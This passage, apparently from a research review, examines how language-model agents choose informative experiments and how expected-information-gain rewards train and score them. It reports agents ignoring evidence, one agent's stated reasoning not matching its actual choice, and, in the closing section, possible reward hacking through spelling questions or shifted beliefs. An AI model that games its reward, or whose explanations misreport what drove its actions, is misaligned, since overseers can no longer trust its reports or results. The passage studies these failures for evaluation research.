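Another test gives reason to doubt that the traces show how the agents chose their experiments. Two agents repeated the task without being told what the 20 mechanisms were, though they still learned how well each numbered candidate fitted. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 57.5% to 44.0%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's hardly changed (61.0% to 60.5%). Without the definitions, Gemini 3.1 Pro could not have argued that a particular mechanism needed an extra substrate molecule, yet its experiments were about as useful as with them.

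This result shows that a model can succeed at the task without the kind of reasoning that earned high marks, so accuracy cannot confirm that such reasoning guided its choices. The original arguments may still have guided them. When the definitions were missing, the model spread its experiments more widely, so it may have switched to a different strategy that worked equally well. It also still had the information that the task involved a catalyst.

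### How often agents leave evidence unused

Ríos-García and colleagues looked for more general habits of reasoning by running agents more than 25,000 times in eight scientific domains. Some tasks, such as simulating a material, mainly required following a known procedure. Others, such as identifying unknown ions in a solution, required forming and testing hypotheses. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or the openly available GPT-OSS-120B.

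For a sample of these runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each step in the trace as a hypothesis, test, piece of evidence, judgement, commitment or final answer. It then linked related steps, such as a hypothesis to the test that addressed it. Software searched the resulting diagrams for patterns, such as a piece of evidence with no link to anything later in the trace, which meant the agent had ignored it.

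Agents ignored evidence in 68% of traces, stated a hypothesis they never tested in 53%, and revised a hypothesis in response to contrary evidence in 26%. The next table gives these rates by model.

| Pattern found in the trace | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some evidence ignored | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Hypothesis revised after contrary evidence | 41% | 21% | 13% |
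| Contradiction left unresolved | 23% | 24% | 8% |
| Some hypothesis never tested | 48% | 44% | 72% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 performed best of the three models on the tasks, but it ignored evidence most often. It also revised its hypotheses most often. It may have ignored evidence more often partly because it made the most tool calls, and a single unused result is enough for a whole trace to count as ignoring evidence. If an agent overlooks 5% of its results, a trace with 10 results has a 40% chance of containing an overlooked one, and a trace with 30 results has a 79% chance.

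The labelling instructions also treated every tool output as evidence, even output such as a list of files, which an agent can often safely ignore. This may be why evidence went unused in 82% of traces from procedural tasks but only 60% of traces from tasks that required testing hypotheses. The 68% figure is a share of traces, not of evidence, and it does not show that the ignored evidence usually mattered.

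The 26% revision rate also needs careful interpretation. An agent has no reason to abandon a correct first hypothesis, so failing to revise is a fault only when the evidence contradicts the hypothesis. The rate of unresolved contradictions is more informative, and it is still high, at about a quarter of traces for two of the models.

In one of these, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trying to identify a molecule from its spectra. It simulated the spectrum of its leading candidate, which showed a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the real spectrum had one from three, and wrote that the candidate must be wrong. Two messages later, it dismissed the mismatch as an error in the simulation and submitted the same candidate as its answer. EIG would not detect this failure to update, because simulating the spectrum was a good test.

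### Can the labels and the text be trusted?

One of the three models under test did the labelling. To check its work, three experts reviewed the labels and links in 25 traces. They agreed with the model 95.7% of the time and with each other 92.6% of the time. However, Cohen's kappa between the experts was only 0.067, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

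Both figures can be true because the experts marked almost every label as correct. Two reviewers who each approve a random 96% of labels will agree on about 92% of them. Ríos-García and colleagues therefore prefer an adjusted measure, which is 0.853 here, but it only rescales the raw agreement. The check shows that experts seldom objected to the labels, but not that they could agree on which ones were wrong or would have labelled the traces the same way from scratch.

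Some of the published figures also conflict. According to the appendix text, Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised a hypothesis after contrary evidence in 4% of traces and GPT-4o did so in 1%, but the table in the same appendix gives 41% and 21%. The table is probably more reliable because its figures are consistent with the overall rate of 26%.

A deeper problem with reading traces is that the text may not describe what determined the agent's choice. In one published example of ignored evidence, the agent had obtained a list of 20 molecules with the right chemical formula, including the correct answer. It wrote that it was looking back at the list to focus on one type of molecule, and then tested a molecule of that type. But the molecule it tested was not on the list. It has 16 carbon atoms, and every molecule on the list has 18. A judge who read only the explanation would think that the agent had used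 the list.

To test more directly what influences an agent, Ríos-García and colleagues changed the record by starting new runs with steps copied from old ones. In the tasks on spectra and unknown ions, starting with one or two steps from a successful run helped little, while starting with nearly all the steps of a failed run reduced the success rate to 12% or less. The record affects what agents do next, but the copied steps contained actions and results as well as reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show how much the reasoning contributed.

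The three models date from 2024 and 2025, and these habits may be changing. In the gene searches based on cell images, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained little or nothing from its results, while its successor, Sonnet 4.6, gained a lot. Ríos-García and colleagues also labelled traces from only one of their two agent setups, the one whose prompt asks for written reasoning before each action.

### Asking people which experiment is better

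Another way to check EIG is to ask whether researchers prefer the experiments it ranks highly. In *Designing Informative Actions*, Arxidin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 scenarios based on 29 published papers, mostly about computing and machine learning. In each scenario, a system has improved and any of six mechanisms might be responsible. An experiment switches off one or more components and repeats the measurement several times. Each scenario comes with four proposed experiments, which Arxidin, Zeng and colleagues scored by dividing EIG by cost.

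Eighteen people with self-reported graduate research experience compared the proposals in pairs. Their ranking of the four proposals in each scenario had an average correlation of 0.733 with the score. With only four proposals, someone who could tell which two were better, but ordered the top two and the bottom two at random, would average 0.8. The result therefore suggests that people and the score roughly agree, but it provides little evidence about finer distinctions.

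The study has other weaknesses. Each person answered 48 questions and 12 attention checks, and 12 of the 18 people finished in under ten minutes. That is less than ten seconds per question, including the time to read eight scenarios. All 18 sessions ran consecutively on one device. The researchers also chose the priors, the costs and the assumed effect of each experiment, and people might have agreed less under different assumptions. Because the score divides information by cost, the study cannot show whether people recognise an informative experiment or just a cheap one.

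A panel of six small language models ranked the same proposals and agreed more closely with the people (0.824) than with the score (0.545). The people and the models may both have been responding to something other than information, such as how complete a proposal looked. Some proposals named only a type of action and described no experiment. People and models ranked these below proposals with a few details, but the bare proposals sometimes scored higher because software had filled in the missing details before calculating the score.

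The same software affects the main result of the work. In a separate simulation, Arxidin and colleagues asked models either to name an action or to specify a complete experiment. With complete experiments, information per unit of cost rose from 13.4% of the best affordable value to 75.6% for a DeepSeek model and 57.2% for Qwen3.8-27B, which they report as increases of 466% and 328%. But the 13.4% comes from the software's default experiments. A random affordable experiment reaches 44.3%, so the models' advantage over random choice is 31 and 13 percentage points. Asking the models to write a prediction as well brought no detectable improvement, much as in the chemistry benchmark.

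### How well judges agree about research ideas

Studies of research ideas suggest how much agreement to expect from expert judges. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 ideas, and their scores correlated with one another at only 0.57 on average. GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with theirs at 0.59. For both experts and models, agreement was lowest on soundness, probably the quality most closely related to whether an experiment would work.

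*IdeaScientist* (2026) reports similar numbers. Two experts scored 50 proposals, and their scores had a correlation of 0.56. The three best model judges had correlations of 0.51 to 0.59 with the experts' average. This comparison slightly favors the models, because an average of two people's scores is less noisy than one person's. If a third expert's scores had a correlation of 0.56 with those of each of the first two, their correlation with the average would be about 0.63.

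High agreement can also come from how researchers set up the check. *Can LLM design high-quality experiments?* (2026) compared a model judge with one human expert on 60 experimental plans, and the scoring guide was revised until the two agreed well enough. Those revisions partly produced the reported agreement, so it is weaker evidence of how the judge would do on new plans or with a different expert.

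Other tests have been less favourable to model judges. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) used 25,139 expert ratings and found that models rated almost every idea as acceptable, while experts rated weak ideas harshly. Encouraging the models to use extreme scores increased the spread of their ratings by only 0.33 points on a nine-point scale. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026), experts judged which research question in each of 50 pairs was less obvious. They agreed with each other 60% of the time, but an expert and a model agreed as little as 22% of the time.

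None of these studies had judges rate how much an experiment would reduce uncertainty, so they do not directly test judges of informativeness. But a reluctance to give low scores would be a serious fault in such a judge, which needs to recognise uninformative experiments.

### Can models recognise compelling evidence?

Choosing an informative experiment requires some idea of how convincing each possible result would be. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* tested this ability with biological hypotheses that published data had already shown to be true or false. One kind of hypothesis was that a particular drug reduces the activity of a particular gene in one type of cancer cell. The model read up to 16 related results and estimated the probability that the hypothesis was true.

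Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol had some ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones. Given one of each, they would assign the true one a higher probability about three times in four. But neither model's probabilities had a significantly lower average squared error than answering 50% every time.

The models' probabilities were generally too low, perhaps partly because the test was built so that half of the hypotheses were true, whereas a biologist would expect most claims of this kind to be false. When the researchers told the models to start from 50%, the probabilities became somewhat more accurate, but the models got worse at telling true hypotheses from false ones.

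The models also overreacted to individual results. Qwen3-30B-A3B answering without reasoning overreacted the most, changing its beliefs by about eight times as much, on the log-odds scale, as the results justified. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol overreacted less. This is consistent with the finding that agents often ignore evidence. An agent can ignore one result and overreact to the next, and Ríos-García and colleagues did not measure how much beliefs changed.

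Models sometimes disagreed with biologists about which results were relevant. In the drug experiments, Opus 5 gave more weight to broad summaries across all genes than to specific measurements. All the models gave too little weight to results from other drugs that work in the same way. An agent with these tendencies could choose poor experiments even if it tried to maximise information, because it would misjudge how much it could learn from each one.

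In the same work's test of choosing experiments, the EIG methods gained about 2.5 times as much information as the best prompted model. The test probably favours those methods, because one version of the trained model Ibis0 supplied the beliefs they used and another version measured how much uncertainty had fallen.

Ibis0 gave much more accurate probabilities than the other models, but it chose experiments no better than they did when simply asked to pick one. It had an advantage only when software used its probabilities to calculate the EIG of every option and picked the highest.

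## Whether agents improve when they are trained or guided to gain information

The Ibis0 result came from changing how one model's experiments were chosen, so a difference in general ability between models cannot explain any improvement in its answers. This makes it stronger evidence than a comparison between models, such as the link between design grades and accuracy in the chemistry benchmark.

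A method that raises information gain may also make the model guess sooner, reason for longer or use knowledge from a stronger model, and any of these could be the reason its answers improve.

### Letting a program pick the question

*BED-LLM* leaves the language model as it is and adds a program that picks the questions. Hartmann and colleagues rebuilt it for Twenty Questions, where each turn has four steps:

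1. The model lists about 15 things that the hidden target could be, and the program removes those that contradict earlier answers.
2. The model proposes 15 questions.
3. The model estimates the probability of a "yes" to each question for each remaining candidate.
4. The program calculates the EIG of every question from these estimates and asks the best one.

If 15 animals remain and all the answers are clear-cut, a question whose answer is yes for three of them has an EIG of 0.722 bits, and one whose answer is yes for seven has an EIG of 0.997 bits. But if the hidden animal is not among the 15, these figures only measure how much each question is expected to narrow a list that doesn't contain it.

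In Hartmann and colleagues' own results with Qwen2.5-14B, *BED-LLM* did well on plants but solved substantially fewer animal games than the same model without it, even though they describe such methods as consistently better than simply prompting a model for its next question. Kriz and colleagues also rebuilt the method, using a small model called Gemma 4 E4B. In some categories, it solved fewer games and gained less information per question than the same model asking questions without any reasoning. Picking the question with the highest estimated EIG therefore did not reliably produce more information, probably because the estimates came from a small model's own beliefs. The method is also slow, taking 2,376 seconds per game in Kriz and colleagues' tests, compared with 39 for a model trained to ask good questions directly.

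Battleship suits this approach better because a program can generate the possible boards without needing a language model to list them. In *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (2025), Grand, Pepe, Andreas and Tenenbaum had an agent ask questions about hidden ships before firing at them. Picking questions by EIG raised the information gained per question by up to 0.227 bits. Their full system raised the win rate of a fairly weak model, Llama 4 Scout, against human players from 8% to 82%. The full system also chose the agent's shots, so the higher win rate can't be attributed to better questions alone.

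### Rewarding a model for informative questions

Training can move the calculation out of the game, so that the model asks good questions unaided. Kriz and colleagues did this with Gemma 4 E4B and a fixed list of 200 animals:

1. The model receives a partly played game, one of 1,200 positions taken from games that GPT-5 played.
2. It writes out its reasoning and asks a question, and does this eight times from the same position.
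3. GPT-5 estimates the probability of "yes", "no" and "maybe" for each animal on the list.
4. A program updates the probability of each animal from the answers so far and calculates the EIG of each question.
5. Training makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. It applies to the reasoning as well as the question.

The reward for asking question x after the history h is

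reward(x) = Σ p(θ | h) × Σ p(y | θ, x) × log [ p(y | θ, x) / p(y | h, x) ]

where θ is an animal and y an answer. The outer sum runs over the 200 animals and the inner one over the three answers. This is the second form of EIG, calculated from the answers. None of the probabilities come from the model in training, so it cannot raise its score by changing its beliefs.

The trained model solved more games than the untrained one in all four categories (animals, plants, celebrities and countries), although it had trained only on animals. The untrained model solved fewer games in every category when it reasoned first, so reasoning by itself did not cause the improvement. A version trained to ask questions without reasoning solved more games than the untrained model on animals but fewer on plants.

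The trained model also gained the most information per question in every category except celebrities, where it still solved the most games. However, this measure depends partly on success. A game with 200 possible animals can yield at most 7.64 bits, however long it lasts. A failed game of 20 questions therefore averages at most 0.38 bits per question, while a game solved in ten can average 0.76. A model that only guessed sooner, once it had enough evidence, would score higher even if its questions were no more informative.

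### When the reward uses the model's own beliefs

Hartmann and colleagues had published a similar method a few months earlier, but theirs took the candidates and answer probabilities from the model in training, as in *BED-LLM*, and rewarded success as well as EIG. A correct guess earned 5 points and every other question lost 1, counted over three turns. For the first half of training, success was the only reward, because the model rarely made specific guesses at the start.

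This training more than doubled the success rate of Qwen2.5-7B but raised that of Qwen2.5-14B by only 4.2 percentage points on animals and 1.8 on plants. The trained 7B model also named specific candidates earlier and more often, so it may have won more games partly by guessing at the right time. Hartmann and colleagues leave separating the two rewards to future work.

Kriz and colleagues ran the earlier method on Gemma without the success reward. When the model did not reason before asking a question, it did no better than the untrained model. This suggests that the success reward accounted for much of the improvement in the original study, although the two studies used different base models. With reasoning switched on during the games, the model did much better, but still worse than Kriz and colleagues' own model on animals, plants and countries.

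They attribute their advantage partly to keeping the reward separate from the model's beliefs. But their probabilities came from GPT-5, a far stronger model than Gemma, and the earlier method had no help from a stronger model. Testing a reward based on a frozen copy of Gemma's beliefs would show how much of the advantage came from the separation and how much from GPT-5's knowledge.

### Lucky answers and missing animals

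Kriz and colleagues also varied the reward itself. The next table shows the results on animals, converted to bits.

| Reward used in training | Information per question (bits) | Games solved |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain, 200 animals | 0.476 | 43.3% |
| Realised gain, 200 animals | 0.418 | 34.0% |
| Expected gain, 100 animals | 0.476 | 41.3% |
| Expected gain, 100 mammals | 0.353 | 16.7% |

Rewarding realised gain also rewards luck, such as asking "Is it a horse?" when the hidden animal is a horse. Expected gain removes this noise by averaging over all the animals and answers. Training on expected gain also led to more solved games on plants and countries, but training on realised gain did better on celebrities (23.3% compared with 17.3%). Each figure comes from 150 games played by a single trained model, so a second training run could change some of these comparisons.

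Realised gain has another fault when the animals used in training games differ from those on the scorer's list. Suppose an eighth of the listed animals are birds, but half of the training games are about birds. "Is it a bird?" would then earn 1.6 bits on average, although a yes/no question can provide at most 1 bit on average. This happens because a "yes" earns 3 bits, based on the scorer's probability of one in eight, but is the correct answer in half the games. A reward based on expected gain would still be 0.544 bits. Kriz and colleagues used only 100 of their 200 animals as targets, so a milder version of this mismatch may have affected their comparison.

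Training on mammals alone made the model a worse questioner, even though its reward was calculated perfectly, because the reward was misspecified: the list of animals left out most of the animal kingdom. The model did worse than the untrained model on animals that are not mammals, as one would expect if it had learned that asking about mammals is pointless. It also did worse on mammals than the model trained on 100 varied animals.

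When the list grew from 100 to 200 animals, the share of plant games solved rose from 28.0% to 40.7%, but information per question barely changed, from 0.375 to 0.387 bits. Some of the rise may be chance. If it is real, the model learned something useful from the longer list, such as when to guess, that the information measure hardly captures.

### Rewarding questions that pay off later

The rewards above score only the next question. To test the value of looking further ahead, Kriz and colleagues built a medical puzzle with the same structure as the example of the meter whose labels might be swapped. The puzzle has 32 possible diseases and 24 tests in three groups of eight, but only one group is informative for a given patient. One further test identifies that group but gives no information about the disease.

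They trained a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, to choose tests, with a reward that covered either one step or two. The next table shows how often an ideal reasoner could name the disease from the test results.

| Tests so far | One-step reward | Two-step reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2% | 3.1% |
| 3 | 21.9% | 27.1% |
| 5 | 30.2% | 75.0% |

The two-step model learned to use its first test to find the informative group. That test revealed nothing about the disease, so the model's score after one test was 3.1%, or chance (one in 32). By the fifth test it was far ahead. Each column comes from one training run, but the gap is large and matches the theory.

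In Twenty Questions, looking ahead helped very little. Starting from the same 180 positions, the model with a two-step reward gained only 0.017 bits more per question over the next three questions than the one-step model, and a three-step reward did not improve on that. When the models had to predict facts about the hidden object, such as its attributes, the three-step model got 32.7% right after five questions and the one-step model 29.7%, but the difference had disappeared by question 20.

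### From animals to patients

Both groups tested their methods on MediQ, a benchmark in which a model questions a simulated patient before one of four answers to a medical question is chosen. Little of the skill that Hartmann and colleagues' models had gained from training on Twenty Questions carried over. The 7B model's accuracy rose from 46.7% to 47.6% and the 14B model's from 54.1% to 54.2%. The 7B model committed to wrong answers less often than before (33.4% of cases instead of 36.1%), but the 14B model did so slightly more often.

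The results from Kriz and colleagues look better, but they come from a different model than the one trained on animals. This model was trained on a medical version of Twenty Questions, with 50 diseases in each of three specialties. The trained and untrained models each asked five questions, and GPT-5 then made a diagnosis from the answers. This is a good design because GPT-5 makes the diagnosis in both cases and only the questions differ.

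Accuracy rose from 90.5% to 94.7% on skin diseases absent from the training lists, and from 84.8% to 90.2% in specialties outside the training, such as psychiatry and cardiology. Together these gains are nine more correct diagnoses in 187 cases, which could be partly chance. GPT-5 also gave the right diagnosis a higher probability in both groups, by about 3 and 5 percentage points. The evidence suggests that training on similar material has a modest benefit, but it does not show that training on animal-guessing games improves diagnosis.

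### Equations from a model, experiments from a program

In a third approach, which involves no training, the language model only proposes theories and statistical code does the rest. Murphy built such a system, the Model Discovery Agent, and tested it mainly on ChemBench, a set of 57 simulated chemical reactions. The task is to find the equation that predicts a reaction's speed from seven settings, such as temperature and ingredient concentrations.

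The agent starts with three measurements, nine standard equations and up to 12 more that GPT-5.6 Luna proposes. Code fits every equation to the data and weights it by how well it fits, with a penalty for extra parameters. The agent then runs the experiment for which the weighted equations' predictions differ most. If even the best equation fits poorly, the language model receives the errors and proposes new equations.

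Disagreement is a rough substitute for EIG. If two equations predict speeds of 10 and 11, their disagreement is 100 times as large as when they predict 1 and 1.1. But ChemBench's measurement error grows in proportion to the speed, so both experiments distinguish the equations equally well. Even so, after 25 measurements the agent predicted new reactions accurately enough to pass in 78.4% of runs. LLM-AutoSciLab, an earlier agent that also combines a language model with equation fitting, passed in 15.8% of runs.

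*Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (Yuh, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system that approximates EIG more closely. Claude Opus 5.5 proposes equations, and code calculates how much each possible experiment should reveal about which equation is right and what its parameter values are. On ChemBench, BoxingGym and NewtonBench, the model receives anonymous variable names and no task description, so it is less likely to recall a textbook law.

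The system had the lowest final prediction error on these three benchmarks and on ForceBench, a set of worlds from *DiscoverPhysics*. Yuh and colleagues also checked whether the equations found were exact or only included the true equation as a special case, as a quadratic equation includes a straight line. LLM-AutoSciLab never found an exact equation on BoxingGym, ForceBench or NewtonBench, although on NewtonBench it often chose one that included the true law. The new system found exact laws on all four benchmarks. This check excludes runs where the system had no symbols to express the true law, including six of the 15 ForceBench runs.

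A run on what appears to be the outbreak task shows how the two parts depend on each other. The model did not propose the true equation until the ninth observation, so until then the code was choosing experiments to distinguish between equations that were all wrong. Once the true equation was on the list, it immediately ranked first.

### Better experiments or better hypotheses

These systems beat their rivals, but not necessarily because their experiments were more informative. Murphy tested the choice of experiments and the language model's hypotheses separately. After 15 measurements, choosing experiments by disagreement instead of at random multiplied the prediction error by 0.31 (95% interval 0.13 to 0.70). Adding the language model's equations to the nine standard ones multiplied it by 0.06 (0.03 to 0.11). The first test covered 12 reactions and the second all 57, so the figures are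 only roughly comparable, but better hypotheses seem to have mattered more. When the true equation was already among the nine, the system passed every time with or without the language model.

Yuh and colleagues gave every method the same 20 randomly chosen experiments and the same 12 equations, one of which was true.

| Method | Prediction error, relative to the first row | True equation chosen |
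|---|---|---|
| Claude predicts directly | 1.000 | not applicable |
| Claude picks an equation and its parameter values | 0.613 | 79.3% |
| Claude picks the equation and code fits it | 0.369 | 79.3% |
| Code picks the equation and fits it | 0.214 | 84.8% |

Error fell by almost four-fifths, although the experiments were no better. On NewtonBench, however, code was less accurate than Claude, picking the true equation in 55 of 70 runs compared with Claude's 63.

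Better experiments also helped. In an earlier version of the system, choosing by EIG instead of at random halved the final error on ChemBench and cut it from 0.057 to 0.010 on BoxingGym. On ForceBench the reduction was about 400-fold, but in the later version random choice nearly caught up by the end of the run, so that figure is little evidence of a lasting benefit. Each method in the earlier comparison also began with its own set of proposed equations, which adds some noise. EPIG, which targets predictions instead of parameters, beat random choice but did slightly worse than EIG on BoxingGym and clearly worse on ForceBench, possibly because learning the right equation, when it is simple, is the quickest way to predict everything else.

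More information did not always lead to better answers. Murphy gave GPT-5.6 Luna the data that the Model Discovery Agent had collected and asked it to predict new reactions directly, without fitting equations. Luna did slightly worse than when it had chosen its own experiments. Measurements that distinguish two equations help a program that is comparing them, but a learner that works by analogy may gain more from a range of typical examples.

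Yuh and colleagues found another such case in early tests on nine ChemBench tasks, where the measured speed depends on a basic law and on separate effects of temperature and acidity. Experiments chosen by EIG led to the best predictions of the measured speed on all nine tasks, with an average error about one-sixth of that from random experiments. When scored on the basic law alone, they were best on only four tasks. Excluding one difficult task, their average error on the law was 94% of that from random experiments, which is almost no improvement.

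The scoring may partly explain this. The formula compares the same prediction with both targets, so a system that predicted the measured speed perfectly would still appear wrong about the law. But the EIG in this system also counts information about the effects of temperature and acidity, which are nuisance parameters for a chemist who wants only the basic law.

### Earning the reward without learning what matters

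A trained model could also learn to earn the reward in ways its designers did not intend. In Twenty Questions, "Does its English name begin with a letter from A to M?" splits a long list of animals roughly in half and has a definite answer, so it would earn close to a full bit. A model could keep narrowing down the spelling this way and win without knowing anything about animals. Neither group reports that its models did this. Better results on plants and countries would not rule it out, because spelling questions work there too. MediQ is a better check, since a patient cannot say which letter an undiagnosed disease begins with.

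The reward for information alone also gives a model no incentive to finish the game. When two animals remain, naming one has an EIG of 1 bit, the same as any other question that separates them. When only one remains on the scorer's list, every question has an EIG of zero, including the one that would win the game. Hartmann and colleagues' method adds a separate reward for success, which provides the missing incentive but makes it harder to tell what the reward for information contributed.

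Another risk of basing the reward on the model's own beliefs is that the same question can score higher when those beliefs change. If all 200 animals are equally likely, "Is it a horse?" has an EIG of 0.045 bits. A model that, without good reason, gave horse and cow a 50% chance each would score the same question at 1 bit. Training of this kind treats each score as given and does not directly push the model towards such narrow beliefs. But as Kriz and colleagues point out, every update to the model also changes the standard used to score it, so a rising reward could mean better questions or merely different beliefs. Scoring the questions with a separate, fixed model would show which it was.
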